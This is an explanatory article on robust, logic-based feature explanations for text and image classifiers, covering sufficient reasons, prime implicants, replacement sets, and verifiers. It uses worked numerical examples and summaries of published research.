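# Robust feature-based explanations: when a few words or pixels still imply the prediction after the rest are replaced

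## What does it mean to give a few words as the reason for a prediction?

A feature-based explanation names a few parts of an input, such as words in a text or pixels in an image, as the reason for one prediction by a machine-learning model. The explanation is robust if the prediction stays the same no matter how the other parts change within stated bounds. Explainable AI tries to give people usable accounts of why a model produced a given output. Work on robust explanations belongs to its formal branch, which takes its definitions from logic and its guarantees from automated reasoning programs.

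High accuracy can hide bad reasons for a model's predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but an explanation of one of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class.

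### A classifier and one review

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier takes a text, such as a film review, and outputs "positive" or "negative". In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to do this for film reviews and tweets. Their network correctly labelled the review "Still this flick is fun and host to some truly excellent sequences" as positive.

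The network does arithmetic, so each word must first be converted to a list of numbers, called an embedding. If each embedding has *d* entries, a review of *l* words becomes *l* × *d* numbers, which the network maps to a class. La Malfa and colleagues learned their embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which tends to place words associated with the same class close together. The distance between two embeddings is therefore a rough measure of how similar the words are. The network also accepts any list of *d* numbers in a word's place, even one that represents no word, which complicates the idea of "replacing a word".

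A feature is a part of the input that an explanation can include. The review's features are its twelve words, although the network processes the numbers that represent them.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a survey of the formal branch, separates methods that score features from methods that select a subset of them. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, is a scoring method. It makes many copies of a text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and reports weights for a limited number of words. For the review, it might give a large positive weight to "excellent", a smaller one to "fun" and a slightly negative one to "still". These weights show the direction and rough size of each word's effect, but not whether "fun" and "excellent" would be enough to keep the same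 prediction if the rest of the sentence were different.

Someone who gives "fun" and "excellent" as the reason for a prediction is claiming that these two words are enough to imply it, and that claim can be false.

### Three meanings of "enough"

Researchers call a subset of features sufficient if the prediction stays the same when those features keep their values. All twelve words together are trivially sufficient, so the interesting subsets are short. If we keep only two words, the network still needs something in the other ten places, and the meaning of "sufficient" depends on what goes there. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier methods by how they treat these omitted features.

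The method that takes the least computation is to delete the other words, which in practice means replacing them with a fixed baseline, such as the mask token used for missing words when training some language models. A single run of the classifier then shows whether the prediction stays the same. However, the result holds only for that baseline, and a different one may reverse it. Ten blanks around "fun" and "excellent" may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output reveals little about how the network handles real reviews. Bassan and colleagues point out that this problem affects any method that mixes kept values with values from outside the original input.

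Another approach is to sample replacements from a probability distribution and measure how often the prediction stays the same. The subset counts as sufficient if the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small tolerance δ. Anchors, the best-known method that selects features, works this way. The result depends heavily on the distribution. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) uses the distribution of the data, so its guarantee covers the kind of inputs the model is likely to receive.

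The strictest treatment gives each omitted word a replacement set, which contains the values that word may take. The subset of words that are kept is sufficient only if no combination of those values, however unlikely, changes the prediction.

These tests can disagree about the same two words. An invented classifier, for example, adds up points and predicts "positive" when the total is zero or more. The explanation consists of "fun" and "excellent", which earn one point each. Every other word in the review earns none, so the review scores 2. Three of the omitted words, "flick", "truly" and "sequences", can each take five values, the original and four substitutes, only one of which changes the score, by subtracting a point. Deleting the omitted words leaves the score at 2, so the explanation passes the deletion test. Of the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, only the one with all three of these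 substitutes brings the total below zero. Uniform sampling therefore keeps the prediction with probability 124/125, or 99.2%, and the explanation passes at any ordinary tolerance. It fails the strict test because that one combination changes the prediction.

Whether that one text matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to learn how the classifier treats ordinary reviews, 99.2% is a very good result, and demanding perfection would mostly make the explanation longer. Bassan and colleagues accept that the strict sense is not always necessary, and give safety-critical systems as the case where it is. One can also argue for the strict sense from the meaning of "imply". If "fun" and "excellent" imply the prediction as a premise implies a conclusion, then an exception shows that the prediction also depended on something in the omitted words.

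### Adversarial substitution

Exceptions of this kind are often easy to find in text. An adversarial word substitution replaces words with similar ones, chosen to change the classifier's answer but not a human reader's. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a film review in which "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies". In the paper's tests on IMDB film reviews altered by such substitutions, ordinarily trained classifiers had an accuracy of 8%. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy to 35%, and training instead against a computed worst case raised it to 75%.

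*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that harmful substitutions lie close to almost every text but make up a very small share of all possible ones. In over 90% of the regions examined, the models scored above 0.9 on a measure of robustness to substitutions not chosen by an adversary. Harmful substitutions are similarly rare for the invented classifier above. Sampling and the strict test can give very different results on real networks because sampling usually misses the rare failures that a search finds.

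Testing every combination of substitutes is impractical. *SAFER* (2020), a method for certifying text classifiers, notes that the number of candidate sentences grows exponentially with the number of words an attacker may change. If each of the ten omitted words in the short review had eight substitutes, there would be 9¹⁰ texts to run, about 3.5 billion. Jia and colleagues put the median number of combinations per IMDB review at 10³¹ and the largest at 10²⁷¹.

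### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and tries either to prove that the network makes the same prediction for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input with a different prediction. It analyzes the set as a whole, so it does not have to run the network on each input. Most work on adversarial substitution lets every word vary. Testing an explanation is the same task, except that the words in the explanation are fixed and only the others vary.

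A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always settles whether a claim is true. Interval bound propagation, the method of Jia and colleagues, is sound but not complete. For each word, it takes the smallest and largest value of every embedding coordinate across the allowed substitutes, which gives a box that contains all of them. It then computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network. If even the worst value inside the final bounds gives the right class, no allowed substitution can change the prediction. The method is sound because the bounds contain every value that can occur.

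The intervals also contain values that cannot occur. Suppose two units in a network both copy the same input *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is 0.5 plus the first unit minus the second. The units cancel, so the output is always 0.5 and the prediction is always positive. Interval arithmetic treats the units as if they varied independently, and gets a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, it cannot certify the prediction, even though no counterexample exists. An explanation method that relies on such a verifier must keep a word whenever the proof fails, so its explanations are valid but sometimes longer than necessary.

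Exact methods avoid the slack. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) writes the whole network as a set of constraints. Each unit outputs the larger of zero and its weighted input, and a yes-or-no variable records which case holds. A solver then looks for an input that agrees with the explanation, satisfies the constraints and receives a different class. If there is none, the explanation is valid. The method is guaranteed to give an answer eventually, but it may take longer than a user can wait. On images of handwritten digits, for networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, one family of solvers produced no explanations within an hour, while another needed about 53 seconds on average.

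### Another sense of "robust explanation"

The phrase has a second use that is easy to confuse with the first. So far, it has meant that the prediction must stay the same when the words in the explanation are kept and the others change. In work on the stability of explanations, it means that the explanation must stay the same when the input changes slightly. If replacing "flick" with "film" made a method name "truly" and "sequences" instead of "fun" and "excellent", the method would be unstable. A related problem is that explanations can vary between runs on the same input, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's reliance on random samples makes its explanations uncertain.

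Stability and sufficiency don't guarantee each other. A method that always named the first two words of a review would be perfectly stable, but words like "still this" would almost never be sufficient for the prediction. A method that returns only sufficient words can also be unstable, because a prediction often has several sufficient subsets. The method could return one subset for the original review and another for the altered one, and both would be correct under the strict test.

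### Where the idea comes from

The strict notion came to machine-learning explanation from logic, where an implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that guarantees the formula is true. An implicant is prime if removing any condition would break that guarantee. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) used this idea to define the prime-implicant explanation, a minimal part of the input that makes the rest irrelevant to the decision. They worked with classifiers that compute a probability from yes-or-no features and compiled them into diagrams that make the same decisions.

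One example is a classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant if it computes a probability of at least 0.5. For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission, because the four ways of setting the other two features give probabilities of 0.91, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.997. Both are needed, because the probability can fall to 0.04 if only one of them stays fixed. The same applicant has two more explanations. One consists of work experience, first-time application and the passed exam, which give a probability of 0.56 even with poor grades. This explanation is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would lose the guarantee of admission, but it is not the smallest, because it has three features and the first explanation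 has two.

Ignatiev and colleagues reached an equivalent notion through abduction, reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it, and applied it to small neural networks. The resulting sets are called abductive explanations. They describe a model rather than the world, as one of the paper's comparisons shows. For a Republican congressman with sixteen recorded votes, the shortest explanation that Shih and colleagues found for their classifier had nine votes, while the explanations for four separately trained neural networks had three to five.

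*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) renamed prime-implicant explanations "sufficient reasons", and *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) treats all three names as corresponding to one another. Usage has since loosened. Darwiche and Hirth required a sufficient reason to be minimal, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) applies the term to any subset of features that fixes the prediction, even if some of those features could be dropped.

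In all of this early work, the omitted features could take any value. That is natural for four yes-or-no questions, but it made for long explanations even on small tables of data. Across the twelve datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used, with 9 to 32 features each, a subset-minimal explanation kept about 60% of the features on average. In text, an omitted word could become any point in the embedding space, including a word with the opposite meaning, so in most cases only the entire review would imply the prediction. La Malfa and colleagues therefore let each omitted word vary only within a bounded set around its embedding. They assigned a weight to each word and defined the best explanations as those with the lowest total weight. They proved that these explanations are still prime implicants once the bounds become part of the formula, which allowed them to adapt existing search algorithms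 to text.

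## When does a reason hold for every allowed replacement of the other words?

La Malfa and colleagues turn the strict test into a formal definition for a network *M* and a text whose words have the embeddings *x*. Each word *w* has a replacement set *B*(*w*), a region of the embedding space that contains the word's own embedding. A subset *E* of the words is robust if

*M*(*x′*) = *M*(*x*)

for every input *x′* that agrees with *x* on the words in *E* and has a value from *B*(*w*) in place of every other word *w*. The omitted words vary independently, so the definition covers the case in which all of them take their worst values at once.

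Marques-Silva gives an equivalent condition for features with finitely many values: the prediction must stay the same with probability 1 when the omitted features take random values. The equivalence does not hold in a continuous embedding space, because a counterexample may be a single point that random sampling has zero probability of hitting.

The whole text always meets this definition, so La Malfa and colleagues add a cost function that assigns each word a positive cost. They call a robust explanation optimal if it has the lowest total cost. If every word has the same cost, an optimal explanation is one with the fewest words.

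### A worked example

An invented classifier scores the review "A truly funny but uneven film" by adding one number per word, and predicts "positive" if the total is above 0. The table shows each word's score, the lowest score among its allowed replacements, and the difference between the two, which is the most that replacing the word can lower the total.

| Word | Score | Lowest score after replacement | Largest fall |
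|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| truly | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| funny | 2.0 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| but | 0 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| uneven | −1.0 | −1.80 | 0.80 |
| film | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.7 | −3.05 | 4.75 |

Because the classifier adds its scores, the falls add up too. With the words in *E* fixed, the lowest total that replacements can reach is 1.7 minus the falls of the omitted words. *E* is therefore robust exactly when those falls sum to less than 1.7, so computing one sum is enough to check every combination of replacements. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) derive this rule for any classifier that adds up one contribution per feature in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*.

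"Funny" alone is not a robust explanation of the prediction. Replacing the other five words can lower the score by as much as 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.80 + 0.40 = 2.25, which would take the total from 1.7 to −0.55. "Funny" does pass the deletion test, with a score of 2.0 when the other words are removed. But "truly" and "film" also pass on their own, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, so passing is weak evidence that a word explains the prediction.

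No robust explanation can do without "funny" either, because its own fall of 2.50 is already more than 1.7. It needs company, and only some words will do:

| Words kept | Falls of the omitted words | Lowest possible total | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 2.25 | −0.55 | no |
| funny, a | 2.15 | −0.45 | no |
| funny, but | 1.90 | −0.20 | no |
| funny, film | 1.85 | −0.15 | no |
| funny, truly | 1.65 | 0.05 | yes |
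| funny, uneven | 1.45 | 0.25 | yes |
| funny, but, film | 1.50 | 0.20 | yes |

The smallest robust explanations are {funny, truly} and {funny, uneven}, with two words each.

### Words that count against the prediction

The reason for the positive prediction includes "uneven" because keeping it prevents a harsher word from taking its place and lowering the score by another 0.80. "Uneven" itself lowers the score by a full point, and deleting it would raise the total to 2.7, so a scoring method such as LIME would probably give it a negative weight. The explanation {funny, uneven} means that a review containing "funny", with no criticism harsher than "uneven" in that position, is predicted positive whatever allowed words fill the other places. "But" adds nothing to the score, yet it appears in {funny, but, film} because keeping it also prevents a lower-scoring word from taking its place.

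A feature that counts against the prediction does not belong in the smallest explanation if it already has the value least favorable to that prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues give the example of a naive Bayes classifier that guesses a radio listener's age group from whether the listener likes each of four stations. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes stations 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "young". Liking station 3 is strong evidence against that, since the model's probability of liking it is 2% for young listeners and 34% for older ones, but the only alternative, disliking it, would make "young" more likely. The largest fall for this feature is therefore 0, and the smallest explanation consists of liking station 1 and disliking station 2. Words have many more alternatives, so a word that counts against the prediction can easily have a replacement that counts against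 it more.

Something similar happens with pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues explained why a network that separates handwritten 1s from 3s classified a particular 1 correctly. None of the explanations they show follows the digit's shape exactly. They point out that the area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3, so an explanation has to keep pixels outside the stroke to rule out a 3.

### Subset-minimal and smallest explanations

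The explanation {funny, but, film} is subset-minimal but not one of the smallest. Of the 64 subsets of the review's six words, 26 are robust, but only three are subset-minimal: this one and the two smallest.

Papers don't agree on terms for this difference. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural networks, uses "minimal" for an explanation that stops being valid if any feature is removed, and "minimum" for one with the fewest features. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses "optimal" for the subset-minimal kind, whereas La Malfa and colleagues use it for the explanation with the lowest cost.

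An explanation with the lowest cost is always subset-minimal. Every word has a positive cost, so if the explanation stayed robust without one of its words, the shorter version would cost less. But the lowest-cost explanation may not have the fewest words. Suppose "truly" and "uneven" cost 3 each in the example and every other word costs 1. Then {funny, but, film} costs 3 and both two-word explanations cost 4, so the three-word explanation is optimal.

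Adding words to a robust explanation never makes it fail. The added words can no longer change, so every input left to check is one the original explanation already covered. This makes subset-minimality easier to test, because if dropping each word on its own breaks an explanation, dropping several at once will break it too. In contrast, adding a word can make an explanation fail the deletion test. In the example, {film} passes with a score of 0.2, but {film, uneven} fails with −0.8.

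For classifiers that add up a score for each word, a smallest explanation is easy to find. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that one can keep the words with the largest falls, in order, until the remaining falls together are too small to change the prediction. In the review, this means keeping "funny" and then "uneven". This works because no other set of the same size removes more of the possible fall. In most neural networks, the effect of replacing one word depends on the others. Two replacements that each have little effect on the score may change the prediction together, so ranking words by their separate falls no longer guarantees a smallest explanation, or even a robust one.

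Finding the smallest explanation takes much more computation than finding a subset-minimal one, and in experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues the smallest explanations were only modestly shorter. For small networks on twelve tabular datasets, they computed a subset-minimal explanation of every input within half an hour per dataset. On three of the datasets, half an hour was not enough to find the smallest explanation of every input. On the other nine, their figures give averages of about 58% of the features for subset-minimal explanations and 53% for the smallest. On the congressional voting data, subset-minimal explanations averaged 4.6 votes and the smallest averaged 3.5.

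### What happens without bounds

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses the original definition of abductive explanations, in which each omitted feature can take any value between the lowest and highest in its domain. When the input is a text review, the only explanation that meets this definition is usually the whole review.

Suppose the additive classifier computes each word's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the word's embedding. If those numbers are unbounded and at least one weight is nonzero, the score has no lowest value. Replacing any word can then lower the total by any amount, so the explanation has to keep every word.

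A similar problem arises in networks whose units output the larger of zero and their weighted input. As one word's embedding moves in a straight line from its original position, the gap between the class scores eventually changes at a constant rate. If the gap eventually shrinks in any direction, moving far enough in that direction changes the prediction. The explanation can leave the word out only if no such direction exists and no closer embedding changes the prediction.

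Even quite tight bounds can have the same result. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", with each omitted embedding allowed to move by at most ε = 0.1. The smallest robust explanation is all ten words. If any nine of them were enough, they would form a smaller explanation, so moving the embedding of any single word, even an "of", by at most 0.1 must be able to change the prediction. Readers learn little about which words matter most from an explanation that repeats the whole review, but they can see from it that the prediction is fragile.

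This happens with tabular data too. On nine of the twelve datasets that Ignatiev and colleagues used, at least one input had a subset-minimal explanation that included every feature.

### How the bounds change the explanation

Enlarging the replacement sets never makes the smallest explanation shorter, because any explanation that holds for every replacement in the larger sets also holds for every replacement in the smaller ones. The review about the lord of the rings needs all ten words at ε = 0.1, so it also needs all ten at every larger ε. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, explanations had 5 ± 5 words at ε = 0.01, 5.5 ± 4.5 at 0.05 and 7.5 ± 2.5 at 0.1.

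The words in the smallest explanation can change, as well as its length. If a slightly harsher substitute for "uneven" raised that word's largest fall from 0.80 to 0.90, {funny, truly} would no longer be robust, because the largest falls for the omitted words would sum to 1.75. {funny, uneven} would then be the only smallest explanation.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends abductive explanations to any kind of classifier by limiting the distance between the original and altered inputs to ε. Its example has three numerical features and predicts class 1 if *x*₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4*x*₁ is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), which belongs to class 1, an explanation without a distance limit must include all three features. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, keeping *x*₁ fixed is enough.

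The same example shows the full range of outcomes if each feature can move by up to ε on its own, as in the definition for text:

| ε | Subset-minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 2/5 | {*x*₁}, {*x*₂}, {*x*₃} |
| above 2/5, up to 1/2 | {*x*₁}, {*x*₂, *x*₃} |
| above 1/2, up to 1 | {*x*₁} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {*x*₁, *x*₂}, {*x*₁, *x*₃} |
| above 2 | {*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃} |

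As the distance ε grows, the smallest explanation grows from no features to three and never shrinks, but the number of subset-minimal explanations both rises and falls. It falls from three to two and then to one as ε goes from 1/3 to 1. Huang and Marques-Silva write that this number never decreases as the distance grows, but their proof shows only that if changing certain features can alter the prediction within one distance, changing them can also alter it within a larger one.

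### When the explanation is empty

An explanation is empty when no combination of allowed replacements, even of every feature, changes the prediction. For example, if all the falls in the film review were a third as large, they would sum to about 1.58. The total could not drop below 0.12, so the prediction would stay positive even with no words fixed.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with two numerical features. The classifier predicts class 0 for the input (0, 1), and the prediction first changes when the first feature rises to about 0.695. If each feature can change by at most 0.5, the only subset-minimal explanation is therefore the empty set. If the limit is 0.7, the only one contains just the first feature.

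A model's prediction can depend on a feature even when the explanation is empty. In this case, the classifier uses the first feature at either distance, but a change of 0.5 is too small to alter the prediction. A robust explanation identifies what must stay fixed so that no allowed replacement changes the prediction, so it always depends on which replacements are allowed. Someone who reports that "funny" and "truly" imply a positive prediction should also report the replacement sets, because the claim may be false for larger ones.

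### "The reason" or "a reason"

A prediction can have several subset-minimal explanations that share no features. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a model that takes two whole numbers and returns 1 if at least one of them is positive. For the input (3, 2), either number alone guarantees the result, so the two numbers are equally valid explanations.

The number of explanations can grow quickly with the length of the text. Suppose all ten words of a review have the same largest fall, and the prediction stays the same after any five such falls but changes after six. Then every set of five words is a smallest explanation, and there are 252 such sets.

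In the film review, the three subset-minimal explanations share the word "funny" because replacing it alone can change the prediction. In general, a word belongs to every robust explanation exactly when changing that word alone can change the prediction. The word "a" is in none of the three because, although replacing it can lower the score by 0.10, that drop never determines whether an explanation holds.

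Huang and Marques-Silva connect these explanations to why the model did not predict another class. A contrastive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features whose replacement can change the prediction. The review has three: {funny}, {truly, uneven, film} and {truly, uneven, but}. A robust explanation must keep at least one word from each set, because replacing all the words in a set could change the prediction. It therefore needs "funny" and, to cover the other two sets, "truly", "uneven", or both "but" and "film". These combinations are the three subset-minimal robust explanations. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that this correspondence holds in general, with or without a distance limit.

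A robust explanation therefore supports the claim that its words are enough for the prediction, but not that the model did not use the others. Someone who saw only {funny, truly} might conclude that "uneven" did not matter, although {funny, uneven} is just as short and just as valid. A word is irrelevant in this sense only if it appears in no subset-minimal explanation.

The definition does not determine which of several valid explanations to choose. When Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels from images of digits one at a time, starting at the top left, the resulting explanations covered mostly the lower part of the image. They considered these explanations logically correct but thought some users would find them unhelpful. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre produced different, equally valid explanations. Whoever sets the order of removal therefore influences which reason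 the reader sees, as does whoever sets the cost function for text. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest computing several explanations of the same prediction, which would at least show the reader that there was a choice.

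## Which replacements should be allowed?

An explanation that is robust to one set of replacements can fail when more are allowed, so the allowed replacements must be chosen before the explanation is computed. A word outside the explanation might be replaced by a nearby point in the embedding space, by one of its nearest neighbours, or by a synonym. Each choice gives a different guarantee, and some guarantees cover inputs that don't correspond to any actual text.

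### Five sets for one word

Suppose an embedding has two numbers per word, and a text contains the word "good". With the rest of the text fixed, a classifier gives the text a score of 2*a* − *b* + 0.5, where (*a*, *b*) is the embedding of the word in the position of "good". It predicts "positive" when the score is above 0.

| Word | Embedding | Score of the text |
|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 2) | 2.5 |
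| bad | (1, 2) | 0.5 |
| decent | (2, 3) | 1.5 |
| nice | (3, 1) | 5.5 |
| fantastic | (5, 1) | 9.5 |

All five words give a positive prediction. Whether a verifier can prove it depends on the set.

The ε-ball contains every point within a distance ε of the word's embedding *x*ᵥ:

*B* = {*x* : ‖*x* − *x*ᵥ‖ₚ ≤ ε}

The number *p* determines how we measure distance. With *p* = 2, distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the ball is a disc. With *p* = ∞, distance is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the ball is a square.

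The nearest-word set contains the word and its *k* nearest neighbours. For *k* = 3 these are "good", "bad", "decent" and "nice". The convex hull of that set contains every weighted average of their embeddings,

λ₁*x*₁ + … + λₙ*x*ₙ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1,

which here is the triangle with "bad", "decent" and "nice" at its corners and "good" inside. The bounding box contains every point *x* whose coordinates all lie between the smallest and largest values found among the words:

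minᵢ *x*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ *x*⁽ʲ⁾ ≤ maxᵢ *x*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ for every coordinate *j*.

In the example, it is the square from 1 to 3 in both directions. A synonym list is a fixed set of words that someone has judged interchangeable, regardless of where their embeddings lie. It might contain "good", "decent", "nice" and "fantastic", whose embedding is far away, but not "bad".

| Replacement set for "good" | Lowest score in the set | Prediction constant |
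|---|---|---|
| ε-ball, *p* = 2, ε = 1 | 0.26 | yes |
| ε-ball, *p* = 2, ε = 1.5 | −0.85 | no |
| Three nearest words | 0.5 | yes |
| Convex hull of these words | 0.5 | yes |
| Bounding box around them | −0.5 | no |
| Synonym list | 1.5 | yes |

### Points that are no word

The box fails at the point (1, 3), which combines the first coordinate of "bad" with the second coordinate of "decent". Its score is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, but no word has that embedding. The larger ball fails for the same reason. A disc must have a radius of at least 1.41 to reach "nice", and a disc that large also contains points with negative scores, none of which is the embedding of a word.

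A proof over the box therefore covers every word inside it, but a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any text. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) make the same point about the ball in *The King is Naked*. If a prediction is constant over the ball, it is constant for all the words in it, but the converse is generally false. They add that a small region that contains no words can stop a verifier from certifying a much larger region that is safe.

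As a result, explanations include extra words. A method that tests the box would have to keep "good" because of the point (1, 3), even though none of the three neighbours changes the prediction. The longer explanation is still valid, but a reader can't tell whether it includes "good" because of a real word or because of a point in the embedding space that matches no word. Running the classifier on the actual words would settle this when there are few enough combinations. For example, ten omitted words with three neighbours each give about a million texts.

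Researchers accept the box because verifiers handle it efficiently. La Malfa and colleagues describe it as an over-approximation of the convex hull that makes robustness checks faster, and Jia and colleagues draw the same kind of box around a fixed list of substitutes. How much empty space the box adds depends on the embedding. In the example, the hull has an area of 1.5 and the box an area of 4. Jia and colleagues warn that the box may be especially loose around pre-trained word vectors that stay fixed, and note that boxes can fit words more tightly in a different vector space. A box in *d* dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so more dimensions leave more room for empty ones. La Malfa and colleagues used five-dimensional embeddings, so each box had up to 32 corners, while a box in 50 dimensions would have about 10¹⁵.

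The hull also contains many points that are not words. It does better in the example only because the score there is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The lowest value of such a sum is always at a corner, and every corner of the hull is a word. A neural network's lowest score can be anywhere inside the hull.

### Near in the embedding, different in meaning

In the example, the ball with ε = 1 contains "bad" and "decent" but not "nice". Real embeddings can also place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because the two words fit into nearly all the same sentences. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska explain that many embeddings follow the distributional hypothesis, giving similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts.

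An embedding trained on the sentiment task should separate these two, because the classifier needs to distinguish them, but it may place neutral words with unrelated meanings close together. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, note that the embedding they trained this way captured only the emotional polarity of words. When they searched for harmful substitutions, they took candidates from the nearest 1,000 or 10,000 words and dropped those whose part of speech would make the sentence ungrammatical. This filter applied only to the search, so their proofs still covered the whole ball, including texts with no meaning.

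Antonyms may be reasonable replacements when testing an explanation, although they should clearly be excluded from adversarial attacks, where a classifier that changes its answer when "good" becomes "bad" may be correct. An explanation is a claim that the kept words are enough for the prediction. Allowing "bad" to replace an omitted "good" tests whether the prediction survives a reversal of that word, while allowing only synonyms tests the much weaker claim that it survives rewording. Both claims make sense, but when the replacements are a word's *k* nearest neighbours, the person choosing *k* doesn't know which one is being tested, and it may differ from word to word.

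La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also object that word-for-word replacement, even from a synonym list, can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice", but never into "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing models with linguistic rules instead. A rule produces variants of a text that show some phenomenon, such as negation, and may add or remove words. An idealised judge, in practice a person or a carefully written template, rejects variants that no longer fit the task. A model whose performance on the task is *p* is semantically robust to the rule if its expected performance on the variants is at least *p* − τ, for a small tolerance τ.

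Their experiments suggest that robustness in a small ball does not give a network this ability. They trained small networks on film-review sentences, and the networks reached about 90% accuracy on the ordinary test set. On templated sentences with a simple negation, ordinary fully connected networks scored 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training for robustness in a ball with ε = 0.001 or 0.01 made little consistent difference. Convolutional networks rose from 38% to 50% and 47%, respectively, on negation, but fully connected networks fell from 47% to 29% and 28% on sentences with mixed sentiment. The balls were tiny compared with the embedding, whose diameter was about 3.17, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of training on larger sets of replacements.

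Semantic robustness concerns the model's average accuracy, and the correct answer often changes with the variant. For example, "the movie was not good" should be classified as negative. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that any particular words imply a prediction. To use the idea for explanations, one would have to write rules that leave the kept words in place and then require the same prediction on every variant. The guarantee would cover only the sentences that the rules can generate.

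### How the size of the bound changes the explanation

Explanations grow with the bound, and in text they can grow steeply enough to make the method unusable. La Malfa and colleagues tested individual reviews at increasing values of ε and *k* on a network with 50 input words. Explanations got longer as either value increased, and for some ranges of ε the search ran out of time before finding one. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the average explanation grew by only two or three words, but the average time for the faster of their two algorithms rose from 8 seconds to 2,540 seconds. They used *k* for most of their results because it was easier to interpret and tune, and made verification faster.

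A value of ε means little unless one knows the embedding. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues computed how far one word could move in the embedding before their method could no longer certify the prediction. On short film reviews, this distance averaged 0.278 of the embedding's diameter with five dimensions and 0.002 with a hundred. Part of the drop may come from looser proofs in higher dimensions, since the true distances may be larger than the certified ones. Either way, a bound that can be certified in one embedding can be too large to certify in another. For some words in IMDB reviews, the certified distance exceeded the embedding's diameter, so these words could be replaced, one at a time, by any other word without changing the prediction.

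*k* is easier to picture, but it isn't a fixed standard either. In the examples La Malfa and colleagues print, it ranges from 8 to 375. A word's eighth neighbour may be close to it in meaning, but its 375th probably is not, so two explanations of the same length can give very different guarantees.

The effect of the bound is easier to see in images. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) used *VERIX*, a system for explaining image classifiers, to find which pixels of a handwritten "0" an explanation could omit at different values of ε, measured as a share of the full brightness range. At 100%, where an omitted pixel can take any value, relatively few could be omitted. More could be omitted at 10%, and more still at 5%, where the remaining pixels roughly traced the shape of the digit. At 1%, every pixel could be omitted, so the explanation was empty.

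So for one network and one digit, the explanation ranges from most of the image to nothing, depending on the bound ε. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable ε is hard to choose, so they provide a colour map that shows which pixels drop out of the explanation at each value of ε and let the user choose. The map is more informative than any single explanation because it shows how the result depends on ε, but each value requires a separate computation.

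### Small bounds or large ones?

Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three assumptions about which inputs count. The first, which automated reasoning tools usually make, is that every point in the feature space counts. The second is that only inputs satisfying stated constraints count. The third, which sampling-based methods make, is that inputs follow a probability distribution, in which case any guarantee can only be probabilistic. A distance bound can be added to any of the three.

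Wu and colleagues object to explanations without a distance bound because they consider it neither necessary nor realistic to allow every possible input. Most images that share a few dozen pixels with a handwritten "0" and have arbitrary values elsewhere look like noise. How a network classifies noise may have little to do with how it classifies digits, yet a changed prediction on a noise image can force the explanation to include more pixels.

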